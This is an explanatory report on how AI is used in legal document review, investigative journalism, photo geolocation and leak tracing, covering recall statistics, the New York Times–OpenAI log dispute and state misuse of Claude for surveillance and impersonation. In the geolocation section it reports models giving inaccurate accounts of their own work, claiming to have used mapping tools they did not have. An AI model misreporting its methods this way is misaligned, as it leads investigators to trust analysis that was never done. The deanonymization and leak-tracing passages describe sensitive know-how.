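*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In US federal courts, demands have to be proportionate to what is at stake, and the judge settles disputes about them. Litigants can use a *subpoena* to demand documents from outsiders, such as a defendant's bank. Grand juries, regulators and congressional committees also use subpoenas in their investigations. A *search warrant* lets the police search a particular place and take documents or devices, but they first have to show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime there.

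These powers differ in who runs the search. After a raid, investigators search the files they seized. In discovery, or after a subpoena, the company that holds the documents normally searches them, and its opponent sees only what the company's lawyers consider relevant. The company therefore controls a search that might expose it. Reporters and campaign groups cannot compel anyone to hand over documents unless they sue, so they rely on public records requests and leaked document collections.

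### How a review works

Suppose a state attorney general suspects a water company of hiding sewage spills and demands its emails about them. The company's lawyers would typically:

1. collect the mailboxes and files of employees who probably know something;
2. remove duplicates, since an email to 40 people leaves 40 copies;
3. rank or classify the remaining documents by relevance;
4. check random samples, including samples of what they plan to discard;
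5. withhold privileged material, such as confidential requests for legal advice, and list what they withheld;
6. produce the rest, with page numbers and details such as dates and senders.

The attorney general's staff then have to search whatever arrives. Both sides can choose among three methods.

In a *keyword search*, lawyers pick terms such as "sewage" or "spill", search for them, read some of the results and adjust the list. This is cheap and easy to explain to a judge, but it would miss an email that refers only to "Tuesday's situation at the north outfall".

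A *trained classifier* learns from documents that reviewers have labeled as relevant or not. The software works out which words are more common in the relevant ones and uses them to score every other document. In a version called continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-scoring documents next, the software updates its scores after each label, and the work stops when relevant documents become rare. The classifier might pick up on words nobody thought to search for, such as "outfall" or the name of one engineer, but if reviewers label documents incorrectly, its scores will reflect those errors too.

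With a *language model*, a lawyer writes instructions in ordinary English explaining what counts as relevant. The model reads each document and returns a label, often with a reason and a quotation. The lawyer compares its labels with her own on a sample, rewrites any unclear instructions, and then runs the model on the whole collection. A model can recognise from context that "Tuesday's situation" was a spill. It doesn't need thousands of labelled examples, but it uses much more computing power than a classifier.

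AI can also separate privileged documents from the rest. A company that produces a privileged email by accident may reveal its legal strategy to its opponent, and one that withholds too much keeps evidence out of the case. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) tells lawyers to review the AI's classifications themselves, because the lawyers remain responsible for them. It also advises checking whether the vendor keeps clients' data or trains models on it.

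### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 documents are relevant. A system flags 30,000, of which 9,000 are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 |
| Discarded | 1,000 | 969,000 | 970,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of relevant documents that the search finds:

9,000 / 10,000 = 90%

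*Precision* is the share of what it finds that is relevant:

9,000 / 30,000 = 30%

*Elusion* is the share of discarded documents that were relevant:

1,000 / 970,000 ≈ 0.1%

A low elusion can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. Here, 99% of the collection is irrelevant, so a system that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 1% and a recall of zero.

In a real case nobody knows how many relevant documents the system discarded, so lawyers estimate the number from a random sample. A sample of 3,000 discarded documents would contain about three misses. If reviewers find exactly three, their best estimate is 970 misses in the whole pile, which gives a recall of about 90%. Because three is such a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from about 200 misses to about 2,800, so the true recall could be from 76% to 98%. There is also a 4.5% chance that a sample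 of 3,000 contains no misses, in which case the lawyers might report that they had found everything. With a sample of 30,000 and 31 misses, the interval for recall would shrink to 86% to 93%, but reviewers would have to read as many discarded documents as flagged ones.

### From keywords to classifiers

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of keyword search on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but had found about a fifth. Some people who wrote the documents had avoided the word "accident" and called it an "event" or an "incident".

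Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in 2011 that software-assisted review could outperform people reading every document. They used results from a 2009 research competition on 569,034 emails, of which at most 1.5% were relevant to any one topic. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), Cormack and Grossman look back on the competition and give results ranging from 67% precision with 87% recall to 88% precision with 69% recall.

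Courts soon accepted the method. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* (2012), a sex discrimination suit by women against an advertising group, involved about three million emails. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of a classifier to search them. Lawyers regard his ruling as the first in the US to do so. The company had agreed to show the women's lawyers the documents it used to train the software, including irrelevant ones, and Peck said this made the plan easier to approve.

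### Language models against human reviewers

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews it had run on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as responsive, the lawyers' term for relevant to a demand, only if it contained evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used aiR, a language model product from the vendor Relativity. The other used Relativity's trained classifier and a team of 24 people, who made the final decision on each document. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and judged 73 of them responsive.

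Measured against the expert, the language model had 88% recall and 29% precision, and the human team had 64% recall and 39% precision. *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website by Keeling, the study's lead author, reports that the AI review took about 18 hours of lawyers' time and the human review about 1,123 hours. The difference in recall rests on a small number of documents, as the model missed 9 of the 73 relevant ones and the team missed 26. But the confidence intervals (78–94% for the model and 52–75% for the team) do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

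Cormack and Grossman offer a different one. The language model's label was final, but in the other review a document had to get past both the classifier and the human reviewers, who rejected about a third of what the expert considered responsive. When they applied the same rule to both systems, the language model's advantage disappeared:

| Recall | Software has the final say | Human reviewers must agree |
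|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% | 60% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 64% |

The classifier's 97% recall is less impressive than it looks, because it passed on 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and picking that many at random would have given a recall of 76%. The language model flagged only about 22% of the collection. S-CAL, another classifier, is a stronger rival to the language model. Cormack and Grossman trained it on 2,000 of the human team's labels, and it roughly matched the language model at both of the model's usable settings. It also let them adjust the balance between recall and precision much more finely. The language model still saved labour, since labelling 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours at the human team's pace of 30 to 40 an hour. But converting the documents to numerical form took less than an hour, and S-CAL then ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer.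 An audit office or a small charity could run such software without sending confidential files to a vendor.

Both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. Keeling's appeared on the website of the company that sells aiR, and Cormack and Grossman devised the rival method. But the two accounts agree on the main numbers, and Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data.

The expert also made mistakes. After the blind review, he reread 151 documents that he had marked not responsive but the model had flagged, this time with the model's reasons. He changed 10 to responsive and 6 to "borderline". Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had either missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents or been wrongly persuaded by the model's fluent reasoning, and that the study had no second expert to settle which. Nobody tested whether the model's reasons could also persuade him to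 reverse his decision on documents he had marked responsive.

Such disagreement is normal. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professional reviewers each listed the responsive documents in a collection, and only 16–35% of the documents on either list were on both. When one expert repeated his own reviews, the overlap was 60–81%. A stronger model might raise precision, but it can't agree with all the experts when they disagree with each other.

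The most worrying result for overseers may be that the human team's own quality check showed a recall of 100% when the true figure was 64%. The team had correctly used a method that courts accept. According to Cameron, the standard check cannot detect a document that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected, and the rejection also trains the classifier to discard similar documents.

The study covers one case and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid scandal was so widely publicised that the model may have learned about it in training, so it might do worse on an obscure fraud. Cameron adds that every result is a yes-or-no label. The study did not test summaries, timelines or accounts of who knew what, although lawyers already rely on AI for them. Investigators would most want a frontier model for these tasks, since a cheap classifier can already do much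 of the sorting.

### Who gains

AI could make a huge document production manageable for a small team. Reading 30 to 40 documents an hour each, a dozen or more people would need a year to get through a million. If a model flags 30,000 of them, as in the worked example, one person could read those in about half a year, or three people in two months. The team would miss a tenth of the relevant documents, but without software it might never finish the review.

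One way a rich defendant can take back some of this advantage is to *bury* the evidence by producing more documents than anyone asked for. The system in the example wrongly flags about 2% of irrelevant documents. If the water company adds another million irrelevant documents, the system flags about 21,000 more, and precision falls from 30% to about 18%. The attorney general's staff then have to read 51,000 documents instead of 30,000, and the extra ones are all irrelevant. That is still far fewer than two million, so AI makes burying less effective but doesn't end it.

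A defendant can also withhold documents by narrowing the search before the AI starts. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn used 25 search strings to cut down the collection, then ran the AI tool aiR on what remained. The plaintiffs objected that the strings might have removed relevant documents. According to Berger's *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, the California court rejected the objection because the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular string was deficient. It also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error rates and elusion estimates, calling the request "discovery on discovery".

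The court had a practical reason, since running aiR on every file of the 19 employees would have meant processing several terabytes. But under the ruling, the requesting side needs evidence of a defect to get the figures that might reveal one. Suppose the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents and the model finds 90% of those. The combined recall is 63%, but checking the model alone would give 90%. As the Redgrave test showed, a company can also disclose its figures honestly and still be badly wrong. A better safeguard would be to have somebody outside the review team read a random sample from the whole collection, including everything the keywords removed. In *Da Silva Moore*, the women's lawyers could at least see how the other side was training its software.

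English law is moving in a similar direction. In *Gormsen v Meta* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal allowed AI in document review but did not require it. The tribunal did not consider its use generally inappropriate where there are stringent human tests and checks.

Finally, a defendant can *dispute* everything, using a model to draft a detailed objection to each request and a plausible claim of privilege for each withheld email. The other side can draft replies just as quickly, but a judge still has to rule on the disputes, and delay usually helps the party that holds the documents.

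### Documents that nobody produced

A search tool can only rank the documents it is given. If the water company's managers discussed the spills on their personal phones or deleted the emails, or if the lawyers left one manager's mailbox out of the collection, the attorney general's model cannot find those messages, however capable it is. Recall figures also exclude them, so a search with 90% recall in a collection that contains only half of the relevant documents has found 45% of all the relevant documents.

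A model can list documents that are missing but mentioned in others, as in the copper mine example. It can also point out gaps in a numbered series, or monthly meetings with no minutes for March. An investigator then has to use a legal power to follow up, for instance by subpoenaing someone who attended the meetings or questioning an employee under oath. Courts can punish a party that destroys evidence, but only if someone discovers the destruction. In US federal courts, a judge who finds that the party did so deliberately can tell the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party.

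### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news publishers later joined it. Deccan Chronicle's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026) puts the alleged copying at more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times. OpenAI argues that training on published text is "fair use", which copyright law permits. The publishers wanted to know how much of their work OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. To find out, they needed to inspect OpenAI's training data and chat logs, which OpenAI was not going to allow voluntarily.

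The publishers began with OpenAI's training data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It offered instead to let the publishers' experts search on its laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In November the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines.

Another problem was that OpenAI was deleting the logs. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), her order of 16 May, records that OpenAI asked her to reconsider on 15 May. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the publishers' demand inappropriate and said the company would fight anything that compromised its users' privacy. The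 privacy concern was reasonable, because the order covered the chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had expected OpenAI to delete them. But the deleted chats might also have contained evidence for the publishers that nobody could have recovered later.

OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI persuaded them to start with 20 million. It then proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused. According to the National Law Review, she reasoned that even logs without any of the publishers' content could be relevant to the fair use defence. Anyone calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also needs to count the conversations in which it doesn't. If OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would also have had to trust that it found all the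 relevant conversations.

Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order what the parties could do with the logs. OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and also objected to a second order that gave the logs to book authors who were suing it. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. He held that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and so had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had wiretapped. Removing names does not fully protect users, because someone who told ChatGPT about a rare illness, an employer and a home town might still be recognisable.

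By then OpenAI had produced the sample, on 15 December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool and added further layers of its own. Wang said at a January hearing that this had left the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. Whatever OpenAI's motive, AI had let it withhold evidence on a scale that human reviewers could not have managed.

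In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that she put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

On 9 July the publishers asked for penalties again, arguing that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about what it could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In May 2025 OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco had declared that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one. When the publishers questioned him under oath again in April 2026, he said that OpenAI could search its logs and had by June 2023 compiled 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed. The publishers also allege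 that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued, some of them in breach of the May 2025 order, and replaced about a tenth of the logs in the agreed sample with others.

These are one side's allegations, although the motion quotes several of Wang's own criticisms. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply, accused the publishers of looking for a way around proving their case and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. OpenAI had also told them in May 2026 that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025, on the machine that held the training data. If that is true, the publishers had been arguing for months over evidence they already had access to but had not recognised.

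AI might have helped the publishers find the 78 million conversations sooner. "Giraffe", the name of the OpenAI project that assembled them, appeared in a list of search terms attached to an email in June 2024. A model reading all the correspondence could have flagged the unexplained name within minutes. But the publishers did not get a full explanation until Monaco's second deposition, nearly two years later. That deposition took place only because Wang found that Monaco had been poorly prepared for the first.

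The lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's internal discussions public. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, describing AI products as "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. The chat logs may help OpenAI more. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI said in a 23 October brief that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats.

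That is about one in 830,000, although at the same rate 10 billion chats would contain around 12,000. The replaced logs probably matter less to this figure than the publishers suggest. Even if the missing tenth had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the count would only have roughly doubled. The answer depends more on what counts as "verbatim" and on whether the remaining redactions hid matches, since some covered the publishers' names and web domains. It also depends more on how often ChatGPT repeated articles before OpenAI installed the filter, which the 88 million older logs could help establish.

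*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers, who were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the central issues without a trial. By July, their fight for evidence had taken at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. A national newspaper can pay for that, and so can a state such as California, which sued OpenAI in November. A local newsroom or a small charity probably could not, even if it had a model that could read all 20 million chats overnight.

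## How reporters and open-source investigators use language models

Most newsrooms rely on leaks, records requests and official releases rather than lawsuits, and some of the collections they obtain are now too large to read. By February 2026 the US Justice Department had released over 3.5 million documents, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

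Lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit try to find most of the relevant ones. A reporter may need only a handful, but she has to be right about each one because she will accuse named people in public.

### From scans to a published accusation

Suppose a reporter receives 30,000 scanned pages and 40 hours of recorded meetings from a city's planning department. Her source says developers have been paying councillors for building permits.

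She first turns everything into text, using software that reads scans and transcribes speech. Small mistakes at this stage can be serious. A lost decimal point turns $1,500.00 into $150,000, and a transcript can drop the "not" from "we did not agree to that". A language model can clean up errors, but it may replace an unreadable word with a plausible one, which is harder to notice than garbled text. She therefore keeps the page image or time stamp beside every line and checks the original before quoting anything.

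The model then *extracts* the payments into a table showing who paid whom, how much, when, and on which page. The New York Times does this kind of work in Cheatsheet, an internal tool that looks like a spreadsheet. Reporters upload documents and apply "recipes", vetted AI routines for tasks such as pulling out quotations, translating or classifying, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. To catch invented payments, the reporter can have the model copy the exact words behind each row and use an ordinary program to confirm that those words are on the cited page. This check won't catch a real payment that the model has assigned to the wrong person. Comparing the sum of the rows with a total printed in the ledger helps catch payments the model skipped.

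The model *links* the payments to councillors by comparing the names with company registers, donation lists and property records. It can recognise that "R. J. Alvarez" and "Bob Alvarez" may be the same man. But if one person in 10,000 shares a councillor's full name, a register of three million company directors will contain about 300 namesakes. The reporter should accept a match only if another detail also matches, such as a date of birth or a home address.

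The model can also rank the leads and give a reason for each. A model asked for suspicious permits will usually name some even if nobody paid a bribe, so the reporter uses the ranking only to decide what to read first. She also reads a few leads from the bottom of the list to check whether the model ranked any too low.

The reporter then checks each lead, first against the document and then against something outside the collection. An email about a meeting shows that somebody planned it but doesn't prove that it took place. The Reuters Institute found that reporters working on the Epstein files looked for flight logs or other public records to confirm such meetings, and that checking a single email could take a lot of reporting.

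Finally, she *seeks comment* from everyone she plans to accuse. A model can list every factual claim her draft makes about a named person, so that she omits none from her letters. The replies may reveal errors she missed in the earlier checks. For example, a councillor might produce a contract showing that the developer's payment was rent for a warehouse.

### Investigations that disclosed their methods

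Before the 2024 US election, a New York Times reporter obtained recordings of weekly online meetings of the Election Integrity Network, an activist group. Ars Technica's *How The New York Times is using generative AI as a reporting tool* reports over 400 hours of recordings, ten weeks of full-time listening for one person. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy* reports 500 hours and 5 million words. AI transcribed the recordings and picked out passages that might interest the reporter. A keyword search would have worked poorly because members did not say outright that they were going to spread misinformation. The resulting article quoted members complaining that "the left" was rigging elections and urging listeners to help Republicans get out the vote.

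The Times has since used the same methods to investigate a company whose chatbot, Elon Musk's Grok, was flooding X with sexualised deepfakes. The journalists collected 525,000 images from the platform and used one vision model to detect women and another to detect sexualised content. The paper reported that at least 41% of the posts likely contained sexualised images of women. A percentage needs a different check from an accusation against one person. A few thousand random mistakes would hardly change it, but a model that counted every swimsuit as sexualised could inflate it badly. Reporters can check for this bias by labelling a random sample themselves.

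ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, used AI to find cases of sexual misconduct in a large collection of disciplinary reports. The prompt included keywords and examples of confirmed cases. Two reporters then reviewed each result and used licensing records to confirm the model's classification, according to ProPublica's *Using AI Responsibly for Reporting*. The model may still have missed cases, so a count produced this way is a minimum.

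CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, built a permanent database called Digital Democracy that covers every bill, vote, donation and word spoken in public hearings in the state legislature. It also includes gifts and sponsored travel (CalMatters, *Data Sources & Methodology*). Reporters reviewed more than a million votes and found that Democrats, who hold the majority, voted "no" less than 1% of the time (CalMatters, 2024). CBS News used the database to show how bills die without opposition on the record. In one case, four Democratic senators who opposed a popular bill stopped it in committee by not voting.

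A year later, CalMatters reported that lawmakers were still avoiding difficult votes, and several then promised to do better, according to The Almanac. Language models contributed little to the 1% figure, since any database can count votes. AI contributes more to the "tip sheets", which flag unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest. In the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*, CalMatters reporter Ryan Sabalow says that journalists still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes.

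The Epstein files were the largest test. The Times built an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the files within minutes and cited the documents it relied on. It also built a tool that searched images and videos by meaning. The BBC relied instead on a custom search system and carefully chosen keywords. Before the release, Times reporters had also drawn on years of earlier reporting to prepare a list of about 30 names and key questions. Kirsten Danis, who edits investigations at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that the hard part was finding what nobody knew to look for.

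One of the most consequential British stories began with a BBC listener who was searching the files herself for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a trade envoy. Police arrested him in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office. She could find the email because the files were open to everyone. If the Justice Department had given them only to a few large newsrooms with excellent AI, those newsrooms might have missed it.

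### Finding where a photograph was taken

*Open-source investigators* work from material that anyone can obtain, such as photographs, videos, satellite images and company registers. One of their main tasks is *geolocation*, working out where someone took a photograph or video. A video of a burning village proves little until investigators know which village it shows. They compare the shape of a ridge, the bend of a road or the spacing of buildings with satellite images until only one place fits.

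Language models have quickly become better at working out where a photograph was taken. In 2023, the open-source investigations group Bellingcat found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could imitate investigators' reasoning but could not locate images by itself. By mid-2025 the best models were beating Google Lens, the usual tool. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes two rounds of tests on the staff's own holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best in June and Google's AI Mode in August. Only AI Mode identified the Dutch resort of Noordwijk from a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel. GPT-5, released between the two rounds, placed the same beach in France and did worse overall than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn.

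In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave the models a harder test in October, with 52 photographs that had never appeared online. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half of the photographs within 25 km of the right spot, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. A 25 km radius leaves almost 2,000 square kilometres to search, while a 1 km radius leaves about three. Bellingcat needs the exact spot before it publishes, and no model came close to finding it every time.

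Bellingcat was responding to Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman" ability. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test on 6,000 Flickr photographs, in which the models had no search engine or other tools.

| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
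| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players | 151 km | not given |

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where Google Street View images were taken. The comparison between the models and expert players is rough, since the players saw different pictures and could look around within the scene. They are also playing a game, whereas an investigator can spend days comparing one photograph with satellite images. The models are better than expert players at quick guesses, but the test does not show that they are better than professional investigators.

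Web search seems to help models a lot in working out where a photograph was taken. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tested six tools on ten photographs from their colleagues' phones in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 390 metres, but it was more than 25 km off on three of the ten. The photograph the fact-checkers considered easiest showed a Los Angeles street with a legible bus stop sign, and Gemini placed it in Japan. With only ten photographs and one attempt at each, chance could explain much of the tools' ranking.

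In the Chinese test, some models also wrote that they had used mapping tools to which they did not have full access. ChatGPT later wrote that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth. An investigator therefore can't treat a model's account of its method as evidence, and has to match the ridge and the road herself.

Performance also depends on the region. The ten models tested in *From Pixels to Places* (2025) did better in North America and Western Europe than in places less well represented in their data. An average score on holiday photographs may therefore overstate how well a model would perform for someone investigating a massacre in a remote province.

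Knowing where a photograph was taken is not enough to verify it, because an old photograph of the right town can still mislead. Columbia University's Tow Center tested whether models could identify a photograph's place, date and photographer, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* presents the results as a warning against relying on the models. If a model were right 80% of the time on each of the three questions, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

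### Error rates and false leads

The best-known measurements of AI's accuracy in news come from tests of chatbots answering the public's questions. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 answers from four chatbots to questions about the news. The journalists found a serious sourcing problem in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The same year, the Tow Center tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time.

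Newer models may do better, and a model reading a reporter's own documents has an easier task than one searching the web. The closest measurement for extraction comes from the law firm Redgrave's test on opioid documents, where 71% of the documents the model flagged were not relevant. The Times trains its reporters to treat AI outputs as "leads, not facts", and its journalists check every quotation or finding against the original before publication. But its award entry includes no error rates for the tools.

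When wrongdoing is rare, even an accurate model produces mostly false leads. Suppose the city issued 10,000 building permits and developers bribed councillors for 20 of them. The model flags 90% of the corrupt permits and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 18 corrupt permits and 499 honest ones, so only 3.5% of its flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are corrupt, *r* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

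*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At three hours per flag, checking all 517 would take one reporter about nine months. Raising *r* to 100% would catch only two more corrupt permits. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If *f* fell to 0.5%, there would be about 50 false flags, and 26% of all flags would be correct.

A second, independent test also helps. The reporter could keep only permits where a company linked to the developer paid a councillor's relative. If this test keeps 80% of the corrupt permits and 5% of the honest ones, about 14 corrupt and 25 honest permits remain. She can check those in three weeks, but she loses four corrupt permits. The second test adds no protection if both tests rely on the same mistaken name match.

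A newspaper can use a worse list of flags than a prosecutor or an auditor can, because a reporter needs only one proven bribe for a story. But a newsroom with two reporters may not have even three weeks to check the list, and then it has to ignore the list or publish something it hasn't checked. A free or discounted model from an AI company would not pay for the checking, and it would bring its own conflicts of interest. Sharing the work might help more. CalMatters opened its database to the public, so local newsrooms can use it without building their own. Several papers could also divide a list of flags among themselves.

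### False accusations and fabricated evidence

George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that AI can misread context and overstate someone's connection to Epstein, which creates a legal risk. A huge archive like the Epstein files can contain the names of people who only sent an invoice or declined an invitation. In the United States, a public official who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove that it knew its claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A newspaper that published a model's summary without opening the document would have trouble explaining why that wasn't reckless. In England, a publisher that defends a story as true has to prove it, and can't do so with an AI-generated label.

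Forgers can also use AI to plant evidence. Danis said false claims about the Epstein files ranged from lines taken out of context to "absolute AI-generated fakes". Guardian reporters who see a screenshot on social media look for the original document in the official release. That method doesn't work for a leak, which has no official copy to compare with, and a clear and accurate summary from a model doesn't show that a leaked memo is real.

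Satellite images can be false too. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest. The repeated trees revealed the edit, and images from other providers showed the buildings. A better forgery might have no visible repeats, but comparing images from different providers would still expose it unless someone had altered them all.

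Fake witnesses may be a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that the company linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator used Claude to help run a front organisation that copied a real Swiss group's identity and published human rights reports. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN, although Anthropic could not confirm that it reached its audience. In another case, an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and impersonate him in chats with his contacts. A reporter who verifies a source only by exchanging messages could be fooled this way. Meeting the person, or calling a number obtained elsewhere, is a stronger check.

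### Protecting sources

A reporter who uploads a leaked file to an AI service gives the vendor a copy. A court can then order the vendor to preserve it or hand it over, as one did with ChatGPT logs. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, the journalist and security specialist Lee recommends Google's document search tool Pinpoint for public files, but only if the user doesn't mind sharing the data with Google. He suggests Aleph for private files. An open-weight model on a computer that never connects to the internet is safer still, but it may be less capable and the newsroom has to maintain it.

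Even if the newsroom keeps the file secret, the published article can expose the source. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information, the system lists the files and channels that contain the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

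The method could work because few people may have had access to every fact in an article. Suppose an article reveals three facts, each accessible to a tenth of a company's 5,000 employees. If access to one fact is unrelated to access to the others, only about five employees could have known all three. Leaving out one of the facts would raise the number to about 50. The method also produces false leads. If one of the five leaked, a careless employer might also punish the four who are innocent.

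Governments are buying similar tools, although their purpose isn't always clear. In an August 2026 memo, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement told its staff that software from ZeroFox would protect them and their families from people who publish their personal details. The agency's parent department had signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox in July. An agency official quoted in *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) said the software sounded like "inside surveillance" and might be used to find whistleblowers. That concern is unconfirmed, because neither the contract nor the memo explains how the system will work.

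A source's writing style can also help identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could match pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person. The models found up to 68% of the matches, with 90% of their identifications correct, while the best older method found almost none. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the writer Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word samples of her work, and it named her each time. It could not identify people who had never published under their own names. This limit protects most civil servants from being identified by strangers, but perhaps not by an employer who has years of their emails. Reporters can reduce this risk by paraphrasing a source's messages.

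Journalists also use AI to look for anonymous authors by their writing style. The Times used it to search hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts for the grammatical habits of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and the results pointed to one suspect. A ministry could similarly compare its staff's memos with an anonymous letter sent to a newspaper.

A source who is identified can face prosecution. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a government contractor and charged him under the Espionage Act with leaking classified information to a reporter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). Investigators traced leaks long before language models existed, but models make the search faster. In Anthropic's tests on simulated social media posts, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to link accounts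 in a sample and classify the people behind them. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read that sample.

States are already using AI against journalists. Anthropic found that an operation aligned with the Chinese government had used Claude while monitoring Uyghur journalists abroad and planning to discredit them. The company banned the accounts behind every surveillance operation in its report, but a ban doesn't necessarily end the surveillance. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators and compiles files on individuals. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the government later ran the system locally with other models.

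## How audit offices and citizen watchdogs scan spending, contracts and government AI use

Audit offices and some citizen groups *screen* spending before anyone has complained, whereas reporters usually start with a leak or an official release. Every day, the screeners collect new contracts or expense claims, compare them with rules and past prices, flag the unusual ones and investigate some of those. They publish what they find or refer it to a body that can act.

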